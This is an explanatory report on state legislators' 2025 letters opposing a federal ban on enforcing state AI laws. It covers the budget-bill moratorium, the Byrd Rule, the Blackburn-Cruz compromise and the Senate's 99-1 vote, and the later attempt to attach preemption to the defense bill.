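# State legislators' letters against federal preemption of state AI laws, 2025

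## State AI laws and the attempts to override them

On June 3, 2025, 260 state legislators from all 50 states signed a letter asking Congress to drop the budget bill's ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. On November 24, about 280 legislators signed a second letter, against adding a similar measure to the annual defense bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy nonprofit that works on emerging technology, published both letters. Neither measure became law. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the budget bill, and Congress passed the final defense bill in December without a general override of state AI laws.

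### Preemption with and without a federal standard

The US Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law. When a federal law overrides state law on the same subject, lawyers call it preemption. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins and Pepper, 2023), a primer written for Congress, distinguishes two forms. Preemption is express when the text of a federal statute or regulation explicitly overrides state law, and implied when courts find an intent to override state law in the federal law's structure or purpose. The ban in the 2025 budget bill was express preemption.

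Congress usually preempts state law as part of regulating something itself. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act, which Thomson Reuters gives as an example of express preemption, overrides state laws that relate to the benefit plans it covers. It also sets federal rules for those plans, so workers still have a federal statute to rely on when their state can no longer regulate the plan.

The budget bill's ban would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years without putting federal rules in their place, and its drafters titled it "Moratorium". The rest of the section gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize government computer systems with commercial AI, as the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Print* (2025) shows. In the privacy association IAPP's *House Commerce Committee floats 10-year moratorium on state-level AI enforcement*, the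 lawyer Omer Tene remarked that federal moratoriums are rare and have typically dealt with very specific technologies.

Some of the moratorium's opponents were willing to accept ordinary preemption. MacKenzie's *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption*, ARI's announcement of the June letter, quotes the group's president, Brad Carson, as seeing "room for a debate" on preempting a targeted set of state laws if Congress also passed a federal framework. Carson objected that the moratorium covered too much and offered no framework. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, took a similar position at a hearing on deepfakes in May. IAPP reported her as saying that Congress could not call for a moratorium until it had passed a preemptive law of its own.

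The moratorium would have left existing state AI laws on the books, and nothing in its text prevented states from enforcing them again after the ten years ended. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, noted in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* that it would bar states from enforcing AI laws but leave them free to pass new ones. She doubted that legislatures would bother to pass laws they could not enforce.

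### What the states were passing

The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), the official bipartisan association of state legislatures, keeps the most widely used count of state AI bills. In mid-May 2025, when it wrote to the House to oppose the moratorium, NCSL (2025) counted about 550 bills that year in at least 45 states and Puerto Rico. The total had reached 1,033 by October, and by NCSL's count 38 states enacted about 100 measures during the year. Chelsea Canada, who runs NCSL's technology program, told a conference of state technology officials that inaction in Congress was a key reason for the states' activity, according to PYMNTS, a trade news site. Canada compared this to data privacy, where many states had passed their own laws in the absence of a federal standard.

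The count of a thousand bills overstates how much new law private companies faced in 2025. *The State of State AI 2025* (2025), by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, found that about 70 percent of the bills on NCSL's list set no obligations for industry. Many dealt with the government's own use of AI, the most common theme in the University of Florida's *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025*, with 223 bills. The Future of Privacy Forum counted 210 bills in 42 states that could directly or indirectly affect private companies' development or use of AI, and reported that about 20 of them had passed their legislatures.

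The moratorium would also have applied to laws passed in earlier years. The consumer group Public Citizen estimated that it would have blocked at least 200 state laws, from bans on deepfakes to rules for autonomous vehicles (Bloomberg Law, *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption*, 2025). By May 2025, half the states had laws on AI deepfakes in political campaigns.

Four laws give an idea of the range:

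- Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 extends the right of publicity, a person's control over the commercial use of their identity, to the voice. It applies whether a recording contains the person's actual voice or a simulation of it.
- Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Developers of these systems, and the businesses that use them, must take reasonable care to protect consumers from known or foreseeable risks of discrimination. A company that follows steps laid down in the law gets the benefit of a presumption that it took that care. In June 2025 the law was due to take effect the following February.
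- Utah has since May 2024 required certain businesses to disclose that a customer is dealing with generative AI.
- Montana allows a political candidate to sue over a deepfake that someone distributes without a disclosure in the 60 days before an election.

Colorado's was the broadest of these. Brookings' *How different states are approaching AI* describes it as a wide-ranging regime with duties of transparency, monitoring and anti-discrimination, and contrasts it with California's approach of passing separate laws for separate problems. One California law requires developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data, and another requires companies to provide a tool for detecting AI-generated content. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader California safety bill for advanced models in 2024. Scott Kohler (2025), in *State AI Regulation Survived a Federal Ban*, judged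 that states had generally shown considerable self-restraint, mostly because they wanted to keep attracting investment.

### The House moratorium

The House Energy and Commerce Committee released its draft on May 11, 2025, and approved it two days later. Republican leaders changed the wording before the full House voted. The version the House passed, which AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025) reproduces, barred states and their political subdivisions, for ten years from enactment, from enforcing any law or regulation "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems "entered into interstate commerce". The ban therefore covered city and county ordinances as well as state laws.

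The definitions were broad. An AI system was any data system, hardware, tool or utility that operates "in whole or in part" using AI. An automated decision system was any computational process, derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI, that produces a score, classification or recommendation in order to materially influence or replace a human decision. Software that ranks job applicants would qualify even if it wasn't marketed as AI.

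The text then set out what states could still enforce:

- laws whose primary purpose and effect is to remove legal obstacles to AI or help its deployment, or to streamline licensing, permitting, zoning, procurement or similar procedures so that people adopt AI more easily;
- laws that place no substantive requirement on AI, such as a rule on design, performance, data handling, documentation or civil liability, unless federal law imposes the same requirement or a general law imposes it equally on comparable systems that do not use AI;
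- laws that charge no fee or bond, unless the charge is reasonable, based on cost and the same for comparable systems without AI;
- any provision whose violation carries a criminal penalty.

The drafting left unclear which state laws the exemption covered. The bill joins the first three conditions with "and" and puts "or" only before the criminal exemption. Under a literal reading, a state law without criminal penalties had to meet all three conditions, which would have confined the exemption to laws that promote AI. Supporters read it more broadly. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, said states could still apply their laws on fraud and deceptive practices as long as those laws did not single out AI, and Kohler also took laws of general application to be exempt. The R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* added that courts start from a presumption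 against preemption. They might therefore have read the ambiguous language as banning only laws with AI as their direct subject.

Even on the generous reading, Colorado's law would have been unenforceable because it places a duty of care specifically on AI. Utah's disclosure rule would have been unenforceable too. For deepfake laws, the outcome depended on whether the penalty was civil or criminal. A state could still have prosecuted someone for distributing a sexually explicit deepfake, but on Cantwell's reading the victim could not have sued under a state deepfake law. The moratorium would also have blocked Montana's civil remedy for candidates. Cantwell was less sure about the ELVIS Act, which she listed only among the laws that the moratorium could possibly preempt. She opposed the moratorium, but her summary follows the bill's wording closely on the split between civil and criminal law.

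The criminal exemption and the phrase about interstate commerce were both late additions. A committee spokesperson told IAPP that the changes followed talks with consumer protection groups and were meant to protect the enforcement of laws on child sexual abuse material. ARI's announcement of the June letter, twelve days after the House vote, still quoted the earlier committee draft.

Representative Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, tried to remove the moratorium from the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, but the House Rules Committee rejected the attempt, so the full House never voted on the moratorium by itself. The House passed the whole bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214. Most of the public debate was about the bill's taxes and spending.

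### Why sponsors used the budget and defense bills

A standalone bill to preempt state AI laws would have had poor prospects. Brown and O'Brien (2025) reported for the Associated Press, in *Trump's 'big, beautiful' bill could block states from regulating AI*, that members of Congress had introduced scores of AI bills but few had made meaningful progress. Most legislation needs 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate, and Republicans held 53 seats. Sponsors instead looked to add preemption to bills that Congress was going to pass anyway.

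Reconciliation is a way around the Senate's 60-vote requirement. It begins when both chambers adopt a budget resolution instructing particular committees to change spending, revenue or the debt limit by a given amount. Those committees write the changes, and the budget committees combine them into a single bill. The law limits Senate debate on that bill to 20 hours, so ending debate doesn't require 60 votes, and a simple majority can pass the bill. Of the 28 reconciliation bills that Congress had considered since 1980, 23 became law, according to *The Reconciliation Process* (2025), a guide by the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act passed the Senate this way by 51 votes to 50, with Vice President J.D. Vance breaking the tie, according to Inside Privacy, a blog of the law firm Covington.

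Reconciliation bills are subject to the Byrd Rule, which the Senate adopted in the 1980s after committees began adding unrelated policy to them. The Congressional Research Service's *The Senate's Byrd Rule* (2025) lists six tests for "extraneous" matter, two of which posed a problem for the moratorium. One covers provisions that don't change spending, revenue, or the "terms and conditions" on which the government spends or collects money. The other covers provisions whose effect on the budget is "merely incidental" to their effect on policy.

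The Byrd rule is enforced only when a senator objects to a particular passage. The presiding officer then decides whether to uphold the objection, with advice from the parliamentarian, the Senate's adviser on procedure. If the objection succeeds, the passage is removed and the rest of the bill goes forward. Waiving the rule takes 60 votes. Much of this review happens earlier, when the parliamentarian goes through the draft with Senate staff in what insiders call a "Byrd bath".

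A provision can save a large sum of money and still fail the "merely incidental" test. In 2015 Republicans tried to use reconciliation to repeal the requirement that most Americans have health insurance. Repealing it along with the corresponding requirement for employers would have saved about $147 billion over ten years. The parliamentarian still advised that the repeal failed the test, because the policy change far outweighed the budget effect. The Senate then kept the requirement but cut the tax penalty for ignoring it to zero, which the parliamentarian accepted as a budget measure.

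Against that precedent, the House moratorium looked weak under the Byrd Rule. It neither spent nor raised money, and the $500 million in the same section did not depend on it. Senator John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, thought it was unlikely to survive, saying, "That sounds to me like a policy change." The Byrd Rule binds only the Senate, so the House could ignore the problem, but Senate sponsors had to address it and rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money.

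The second attempt used the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets military policy and authorizes military programs each year. Congress had passed one for 64 consecutive fiscal years, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) says this is partly why members so often attach legislation that falls under other committees. The act for fiscal year 2025 ran to 794 pages. House and Senate negotiators, mostly from the armed services committees, usually settle a final text, and each chamber then votes on the whole package, so a member who dislikes one provision has to weigh it against the rest of the bill. By late 2025, there were few other bills to attach provisions to. Adam Kovacevich, head of the tech industry group Chamber of Progress, called the NDAA "the last train leaving the station in 2025" in Bloomberg Government's *Year-End Defense Bill Lures Lobbyists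 Looking to Hitch a Ride* (2025).

The Byrd Rule does not apply to the defense bill (NDAA), so preemption did not need a connection to the budget. But unlike a reconciliation bill, the NDAA is subject to the Senate's 60-vote requirement. With 53 Republicans in the Senate, at least some Democrats would have to support preemption or tolerate it for the sake of the rest of the bill.

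## The June 2025 letter and the Senate vote

State legislators sent Congress several letters about the moratorium in May and June 2025. The first with signers from many states came from a multistate working group on AI policy and was probably separate from the June letter. Katie Fry Hester, a Democratic state senator from Maryland, said on May 13 that members of the group were preparing an open letter. She was contacting Republicans who had signed the group's previous letter in December, including Giovanni Capriglione of Texas, according to Privacy Daily's *Multistate AI Group Seeks GOP Buy-In Against 10-Year Moratorium*.

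The next day Hester, seven other state legislators and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University, published a joint letter, *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off* (Gonzalez, Hester and colleagues, 2025). Five days later the online magazine Lawfare ran an adaptation by Hester and Marcus, *On AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States Off at the Knees* (2025). The date and the people match the letter Hester had described, but all eight legislators were Democrats. The June letter followed almost three weeks after the joint letter with different leaders, and ARI's announcement of it does not mention the working group. Capriglione did oppose the moratorium, and Bloomberg Law's *Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers Oppose Ban on State AI Laws* (2025) named him on June 3 in a report on legislators from Texas, Virginia and Utah who were fighting it.

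Legislators also organized within single states. Route Fifty's *New York lawmakers ask House GOP not to block AI regulations* (2025) reported that more than 50 New York Democrats wrote to House Speaker Mike Johnson in May. Fourteen Massachusetts Democrats appealed to the state's members of Congress, according to the Boston public broadcaster GBH (2025). In Wisconsin, two Republicans, Dan Knodl and Shannon Zimmerman, led a letter with 33 signers from both parties and announced it in WisPolitics' *Wisconsin lawmakers oppose federal ban on state AI legislation*.

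The California letter made the most developed legal case. On May 20, two days before the House vote, 35 members of the California Legislature (2025) from both parties wrote to Johnson and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries. They relied on *Murphy v. NCAA*, in which the Supreme Court in 2018 struck down a federal law that stopped states from authorizing sports gambling. Under that ruling, Congress can override state law by regulating private conduct itself, but it can't order state legislatures not to legislate. The Californians argued that the moratorium had the same defect, because it barred states from regulating AI companies without imposing federal rules on those companies. They also conceded that a patchwork of different state rules was undesirable.

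NCSL's officers wrote on behalf of the institution. In a May letter to the House, they asked for "legislative flexibility" on a technology whose effects were still changing, according to NCSL's press release. In late June, they sent a second letter about the Senate's version of the moratorium.

### The signers

The June letter went to both chambers of Congress. By MacKenzie's count, 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent signed it. These self-selected signers made up about 3.5 percent of the country's roughly 7,400 state legislators, so the even split does not measure opinion in the legislatures. But the organizers did find Republicans willing to oppose a provision in President Trump's main bill.

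The legislators objected to the House provision, which they cited as "Subtitle C, Part 2" of the bill, Data Privacy and Security Insider (2025) reported. They closed with a broader request that Congress reject "any provision that preempts state and local AI legislation" in that year's reconciliation package, so the request still applied after the Senate rewrote the moratorium.

Brandon Guffey, a Republican in the South Carolina House, was the lead Republican signer. He took up the subject because of the death of his 17-year-old son, Gavin, in July 2022, when Guffey had just won his primary. Someone had solicited explicit images from Gavin online and then threatened to send them to everyone he knew. Gavin died by suicide less than two hours later. On taking office, Guffey introduced Gavin's Law, which made this kind of blackmail, called sextortion, a felony in South Carolina. The bill stalled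 until he asked the Democratic minority leader for help and added a requirement that schools teach students about sextortion. The governor signed it in May 2023 (Mukherjee, 2026, *My Life's Mission Will Be Forever to Protect Children Online*).

By 2025 Guffey was well known in Washington. In February he told a Senate hearing about his son and called protecting young people online his life's mission (Guffey, 2025, *Tomorrow Needs You*). In May Trump praised his advocacy for the Take It Down Act, a federal law against posting intimate images, including deepfakes, without consent. Guffey also chaired a South Carolina subcommittee on AI regulation. On the day of the letter, he told the Washington Post that the last thing he wanted was to "stifle innovation", but he questioned whether Congress could constitutionally take away the states' right to protect their citizens.

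Liz Larson, the Democratic leader in the South Dakota Senate, first worked on AI as an election issue. She once played a legislative committee a fake recording in which Donald Trump seemed to endorse her and urge his followers to vote Democratic. She used it to argue for a bill on political deepfakes, but the bill stalled, as The Dakota Scout's *AI 'deepfakes' a problem, lawmakers agree, but solution illusive* reported. In 2025 South Dakota enacted an election deepfake law with Larson as prime sponsor, according to Public Citizen.

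According to Common Dreams, Larson told the Washington Post that she could potentially understand a moratorium if Congress were offering "a better alternative", but that it wasn't. Carson and Blackburn had said much the same.

### The organizers and their money

ARI coordinated the letter, according to Pluribus News' *GOP state lawmakers blast federal AI regulation moratorium*. A year later StateScoop, a news site on state government technology, also said ARI had led it. The Transparency Coalition, a group that campaigns for AI rules, listed five organizers in *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*: ARI, itself, the youth-founded nonprofit Encode, and two groups concerned with children and media, Common Sense and Mothers Against Media Addiction. The accounts are compatible, but none describes how the five groups divided the work.

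Brad Carson, a former congressman, and Eric Gastfriend, a technology entrepreneur, founded Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) in late 2023. ARI's *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction* lists both founders among the group's individual donors. Its institutional supporters include Omidyar Network, Inclusive Abundance Action and Coefficient Giving. ARI says it takes no money from for-profit corporations or from outside the United States, and that its donors have no part in running it.

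Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is a grantmaker associated with the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It recommended $3 million in general support for ARI over two years, under its program on potential risks from advanced AI. ARI could spend the money on any of its work, so the grant does not show that Open Philanthropy asked for a campaign on preemption.

Critics targeted this network of funders more than the June letter. Fortune (2025) reported in November that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, blamed public hostility to AI partly on effective altruism, the philanthropic movement with which Open Philanthropy is aligned. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026) later reported that Encode's founder had said in 2023 that most of the group's money came from the philanthropies of Pierre Omidyar, whom the article calls a liberal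 billionaire. It also reported that several Encode staff had worked for Democrats or left-of-center groups. Adam Billen, Encode's co-executive director, replied that the organization was nonpartisan and worked with policymakers of both parties.

The article was about bills in Republican states in 2026, but the two campaigns shared people and funding. Omidyar's network also supports ARI. In January 2026, Encode gave $10,000 to the campaign of Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who had spoken at an ARI event against the moratorium in June 2025.

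These donors help explain how a nonprofit less than two years old could collect signatures in all 50 states, but they explain less about why legislators signed. Guffey's sextortion law, for example, was in force before ARI existed.

### The broadband condition

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee and was the moratorium's main Senate sponsor, still released his text two days after the letter. MLex's *Cruz releases reconciliation text with 10-year moratorium on state AI regulation* (2025) reported that a state could receive money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD) under the text only if it paused enforcement of its AI laws. BEAD is a fund of about $42 billion that Congress created in 2021 to extend internet access.

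The tie to broadband money at first satisfied the parliamentarian under the Byrd Rule. But it also gave opponents a new argument, that states keeping their AI laws could lose broadband money, and they warned that the whole $42 billion was at stake. Axios judged that the tactic had backfired. The opponents' warnings led the parliamentarian to review the text again, and in late June she asked the committee to make clear that the condition applied only to $500 million in new money for AI infrastructure. A revised version limited it to that sum, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

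NCSL responded to this version with a second letter. NCSL (2025) announced on June 24 that its officers had urged all senators to reject the provision, and objected specifically to the tie to BEAD. The letter went to Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Minority Leader Chuck Schumer. Raw Story's *'Reject this': State lawmakers beg Congress to ditch key megabill provision* reported that the signers included Republicans from Utah and Montana and Democrats from Illinois and Rhode Island.

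ARI meanwhile concentrated on Republicans. Two days after NCSL's announcement, it hosted an online press conference with eight Republican state legislators. Participants included Guffey, Wisconsin's Knodl and Zimmerman, and Bo Watson, a state senator from Blackburn's home state of Tennessee. Guffey said that if the moratorium passed, his first plan would be to pass AI regulations "just to challenge it in court". On June 27, 17 Republican governors asked Thune and Johnson to remove the provision from a bill they otherwise supported. Hub City Radio's *Governor Rhoden and colleagues urge Congress to remove AI provision* carried the announcement by South Dakota's governor, Larry Rhoden.

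### The Blackburn-Cruz deal

Blackburn, the moratorium's loudest Republican critic in the Senate, announced a compromise with Cruz on Sunday, June 29. It shortened the moratorium from ten years to five. Only states that wanted a share of the $500 million would have to comply, according to The Hill's *GOP senators reach deal on AI regulation ban*. The new text also exempted state laws on child sexual abuse material, children's online safety, deceptive practices and the use of a person's name, image or voice.

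Blackburn said in a statement quoted by PYMNTS that she was pleased Cruz had agreed to exempt laws that protect "kids, creators, and other vulnerable individuals". She also welcomed the deal because she expected it to make Cruz more likely to advance her Kids Online Safety Act, according to a Politico report cited in *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, an article in the weekly AI policy newsletter Transformer.

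A state law qualified for the exemptions only if it did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. In an analysis published that evening, Arnold and Bullock (2025), two lawyers at the legal research institute LawAI, concluded that the amendment seemed not to protect the laws its drafters wanted to exempt, and that the burden test would probably produce a great deal of litigation. For example, a maker of voice-imitating software could argue in court that Tennessee's ELVIS Act placed a disproportionate burden on its product.

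ARI made this argument about the ELVIS Act in a statement that Cantwell's staff included in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. Cantwell added two objections in the committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect*. She argued that parents and school districts suing social media companies would have to prove that the law they relied on was not an undue burden. She also thought the Commerce Secretary, who must approve state broadband plans, could still use BEAD money to push states into accepting the moratorium.

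Supporters thought the critics had misread the text. The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* argued that laws of general application were exempt anyway, and that the compromise merely named some of them. This is a reasonable answer for ordinary consumer protection law, but it is less reassuring for statutes written with AI in mind, the kind Blackburn needed to be sure about.

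The deal lasted about a day. On Monday advocacy groups took LawAI's analysis to the Senate leadership. Steve Bannon, the podcaster and former Trump strategist, and Mike Davis, a conservative legal activist, reportedly called Blackburn's office to try to change her mind. Davis had already urged viewers of Bannon's show to call their senators and oppose what he called "AI amnesty" for big technology companies. He also said he had texted Trump advising him to stay neutral, according to the Associated Press.

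Blackburn withdrew from the deal on Monday night, as her office confirmed to Axios (2025), and joined Cantwell on an amendment to remove the whole provision. The Senate voted after 4 a.m. on Tuesday, July 1, and Cruz himself voted for removal. Brown and O'Brien (2025) reported in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* that the only vote against removal came from Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who opposed the larger bill.

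### Why the vote was 99 to 1

The margin is weak evidence of how senators stood before Monday night. House and Senate leaders and the White House had all backed the moratorium at first. Cruz said the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept to it, and that Trump had called it a terrific agreement. Cruz had an interest in saying so, but Jim Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, who was on the other side, also said the moratorium had looked as if it might survive hours before the vote. IAPP reported that the amended version had momentum until Blackburn abandoned it.

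Removing the provision took a simple majority, so four Republicans were enough if all 47 members of the Democratic caucus voted for removal. After Blackburn changed sides and Cruz gave up his compromise, other Republicans had little reason to go on record for a provision that its own sponsor had abandoned. Many of the 99 votes therefore look like acceptance of a settled result.

Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota said in May that he supported the House proposal and thought a "hodgepodge" of state rules would be a bad outcome. After the vote, the South Dakota Attorney General's office thanked Rounds and John Thune, the state's other senator, for opposing the provision. Rounds may have changed his mind during June, or he may have gone along with his party at the end. If he did change his mind, several South Dakotans may have helped persuade him. Larson had led the Democratic side of the June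 letter, Governor Rhoden had signed the governors' letter, and Attorney General Marty Jackley had contacted both senators personally.

State legislators were clearly part of the opposition to the moratorium. Axios listed them with governors, attorneys general, labor unions, faith groups and more than 100 groups that speak for consumers and children. The Associated Press included Republican state lawmakers among the conservatives who had worn down support for the moratorium. Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025) placed the vote "after" state lawmakers and attorneys general of both parties had rallied against the measure, but that sequence doesn't show that the rallying decided the vote.

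The letter gave reporters a simple way to show that the opposition was bipartisan. In Washington state, for example, The Spokesman-Review quoted it and named one Democratic and one Republican state legislator who had signed. Cruz blamed his defeat on China, Governor Newsom, a teachers' union leader and "radical left-wing groups". Brown and O'Brien pointed out that he did not mention the Republican legislators, attorneys general and governors who had opposed the measure.

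There is little evidence that the letter influenced Blackburn, whose decision mattered most. She had already opposed the moratorium in May, before the letter, and she agreed to the compromise almost four weeks after receiving it, even though its signers had asked Congress to reject any preemption in the package. Her office's statement, *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025), does not mention the letter. In it, she spoke of working alongside "federal and state legislators", but she was describing her whole time in Congress, and she named parents, innovators and Tennessee's creative community in the same sentence.

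Transformer's day-by-day account emphasizes the last weekend: the governors, LawAI's reading of the text, the groups that circulated it, and the calls from Bannon and Davis. It gives Encode, ARI and LawAI much of the credit for the campaign and suggests that Blackburn might not have changed her mind without them. Two of those three groups had helped organize the June letter. On this account, they did more to defeat the moratorium on June 30 by showing one senator a flaw in a clause than by gathering 260 signatures at the start of the month. The letter may still have helped them be heard, since it had put them in touch with Republican legislators whom they could bring before the press in late June.

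The same newsletter doubted that the result was a victory for people worried about extreme risks from AI. Blackburn had been ready to accept a moratorium that spared laws on children and performers, and she withdrew her support when she learned that it might not spare them. Transformer guessed that a moratorium limited to laws on catastrophic risk, such as the California safety bill that Newsom had vetoed, would have passed. Senators did not vote on this narrower version, but Blackburn's conduct over those two days fits the guess.

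## The November 2025 letter and the defense bill

After the Senate vote in July, supporters of preemption looked for another bill to attach it to. On Monday, November 17, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise, a Louisiana Republican, told the news site Punchbowl News that House Republican leaders wanted to use the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) to bring back a ban on enforcing state AI laws. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that negotiators meant to finish the defense bill by the end of that week. MacKenzie pointed out in *Last-Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak into the NDAA* that neither chamber had included preemption in its version. Scalise therefore needed the negotiators to add it to the final text.

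President Trump endorsed the plan on Truth Social the following evening. He asked for "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" and told Congress to "Put it in the NDAA, or pass a separate Bill". Replacing state rules with a federal standard would have been ordinary preemption, which Carson and Blackburn had both said they could discuss. Trump did not say what the standard would contain.

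A draft executive order against state AI laws began to circulate on Wednesday. House Republican leaders reportedly urged the White House to hold it back while they worked on the defense bill, according to Spiegelstuff's *Technology states fight Trump's AI push* (2025), a news report reposted on a blog.

Scalise did not publish the provision's text or an outline of its scope or length. Some press reports described it as a ten-year ban, but ten years was the length of the House moratorium in the spring. The best evidence of its contents is a letter by the state governments' technology chiefs, who wrote that supporters were advancing preemption in the name of children's online safety. After Scalise had given up, Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025) reported that it was still unclear what the text would have been.

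### The letter and its signers

ARI announced the legislators' letter on November 24, a week after Scalise's remarks. The signers asked both chambers to keep any preemption of state AI laws out of the NDAA. Guffey and Larson had led their parties' signers in June, but ARI named no lead signers when it announced the November letter.

Because there was no text to criticize, the signers wrote about something close to the House moratorium. They objected to a "blanket prohibition" on state and local regulation of AI and automated decision systems, and to preemption that would last "until Congress acts". They seem to have assumed that Scalise would revive the earlier ban without federal rules to replace the state ones. Some of their objections would not have applied to a narrower provision, but their request still would have, because it covered any preemption in that bill.

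Much of the November letter's wording also came from the June letter. *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress* quotes the June letter on "new threats online" for young people and "AI-generated scams" aimed at seniors. In November these became "new risks online" and "AI-enabled scams". The opening of one sentence changed from "Over the next decade" to "In the years ahead", which made sense when nobody knew how long the ban would last. The overlap suggests that someone adapted the second letter from the first, and that most signers added their names to a finished text.

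The best figure for the number of signers is 280, which MLex reported on the day of the letter in *280 US state lawmakers say Congress shouldn't preempt their AI laws* (2025). MacKenzie's *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA* put the total at over 290, but the announcement's breakdown of 176 Democrats, 103 Republicans and one independent adds up to 280. ARI may have raised the headline figure as late signatures came in without updating the breakdown.

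News reports gave a range of figures:

- "over 270" in JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025);
- "more than 280" in MeriTalk, a news site on government technology;
- "nearly 300" in Pluribus News' *State legislators say AI preemption would stifle policy innovation*;
- "more than 300" two days after the letter, from Werner (2025), in *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Reject Nationwide Preemption of AI Laws*.

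Only the figure of 280 comes with a count by party, so the comparison below uses it.

| | June letter | November letter |
|---|---|---|
| Signers | 260 | 280 |
| Republicans | 130 (50%) | 103 (37%) |
| Democrats | 129 (50%) | 176 (63%) |
| Independents | 1 | 1 |
| States with at least one signer | 50 | 43 |
| Share of about 7,400 state legislators | 3.5% | 3.8% |
| Days between the plan becoming public and the letter | 23 | 7 |

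### Why the Republican share fell

The Republican share of signers fell by 13 percentage points, more than half of that because more Democrats signed. If the number of Republicans had stayed at 130 while 176 Democrats signed, the Republican share would still have dropped to 42 percent. The loss of 27 Republicans accounts for the rest of the decline.

Trump's public endorsement in November is the obvious explanation for the loss. It came six days before the letter, so signing meant openly disagreeing with something the president had just asked for. The White House had also backed the moratorium in June, but Mike Davis was still advising Trump to stay neutral then.

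Organizers also had one week instead of more than three, which would help explain why seven states were missing. The shorter time does not explain why 47 more Democrats signed, unless organizers could reach Democrats more quickly. Trump's post could explain both changes, since it gave Democrats a reason to sign and Republicans a reason not to.

Other Republican officials still opposed the ban. A day after the legislators' letter, the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG) sent Congress a letter against the ban from 36 attorneys general, including Republicans from Idaho, Indiana, Kansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, South Carolina, Tennessee and Utah. But an attorney general has a higher profile than most state representatives and may find it easier to disagree with a president of the same party. South Dakota's Marty Jackley, who had contacted both of his state's senators before the July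 vote, did not sign.

Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported in April 2026 that the White House was directly pressuring legislators in Republican states to change AI bills it disliked. ARI had collected the November letter's signatures five months earlier, so that pressure can't explain them, and nothing suggests that the White House pressured legislators in the same way about the letter.

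The drop of 27 Republican signers from June to November need not mean that 27 people changed their minds. The party totals don't show how many of the June Republicans ARI asked again, how many refused, how many it failed to reach within a week, or how much the two lists overlap. Turnover between such letters can be high. StateScoop reported that only 51 of the June 2025 signers also signed the letter that ARI assembled in June 2026.

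### Letters from other state officials

Attorneys general from 32 states, the District of Columbia and three territories signed a letter opposing a ban on enacting or enforcing state AI laws. They listed the kinds of law at stake, including rules against using AI to deceive voters and protections for tenants against rents set by algorithm. They also pointed out that a ban could affect general privacy laws. Twenty states had comprehensive privacy statutes, most of which let consumers opt out of high-risk automated decisions.

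On November 26, NASCIO (2025), the association of state chief information officers, wrote to the leaders of both chambers. Its director, Doug Robinson, responded to the child safety argument by noting that 45 states already criminalized AI-generated or computer-edited child sexual abuse material. He argued that a federal ban presented as protecting children would weaken their protection. The House moratorium had exempted provisions with criminal penalties, but the text of the new ban was unpublished, so it was unclear whether the ban would have affected those states' laws.

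### How the attempt ended

On December 2, Scalise told reporters that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for the provision. He and the provision's other supporters were "still looking at other places", according to Bloomberg Law's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). Unlike in July, no vote put members on record, so the reasons for leaving the provision out have to be inferred from what the participants said and from the votes the bill needed.

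Senate Democrats had the most direct power to stop the moratorium, because Republicans needed at least seven votes from outside their party to end debate on the defense bill. In a November 20 letter, Senators Edward Markey and Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts told their fellow Democrats that they had "direct control" over whether the moratorium became law, and urged them to oppose any defense bill that contained it (Markey and Warren, 2025). Brian Schatz of Hawaii, a Democrat on the Commerce Committee, called the provision "a poison pill". Voting against a defense bill is politically risky, and the letter did not show how many Democrats would do so, but Republican leaders could not safely assume that seven Democrats would accept the provision.

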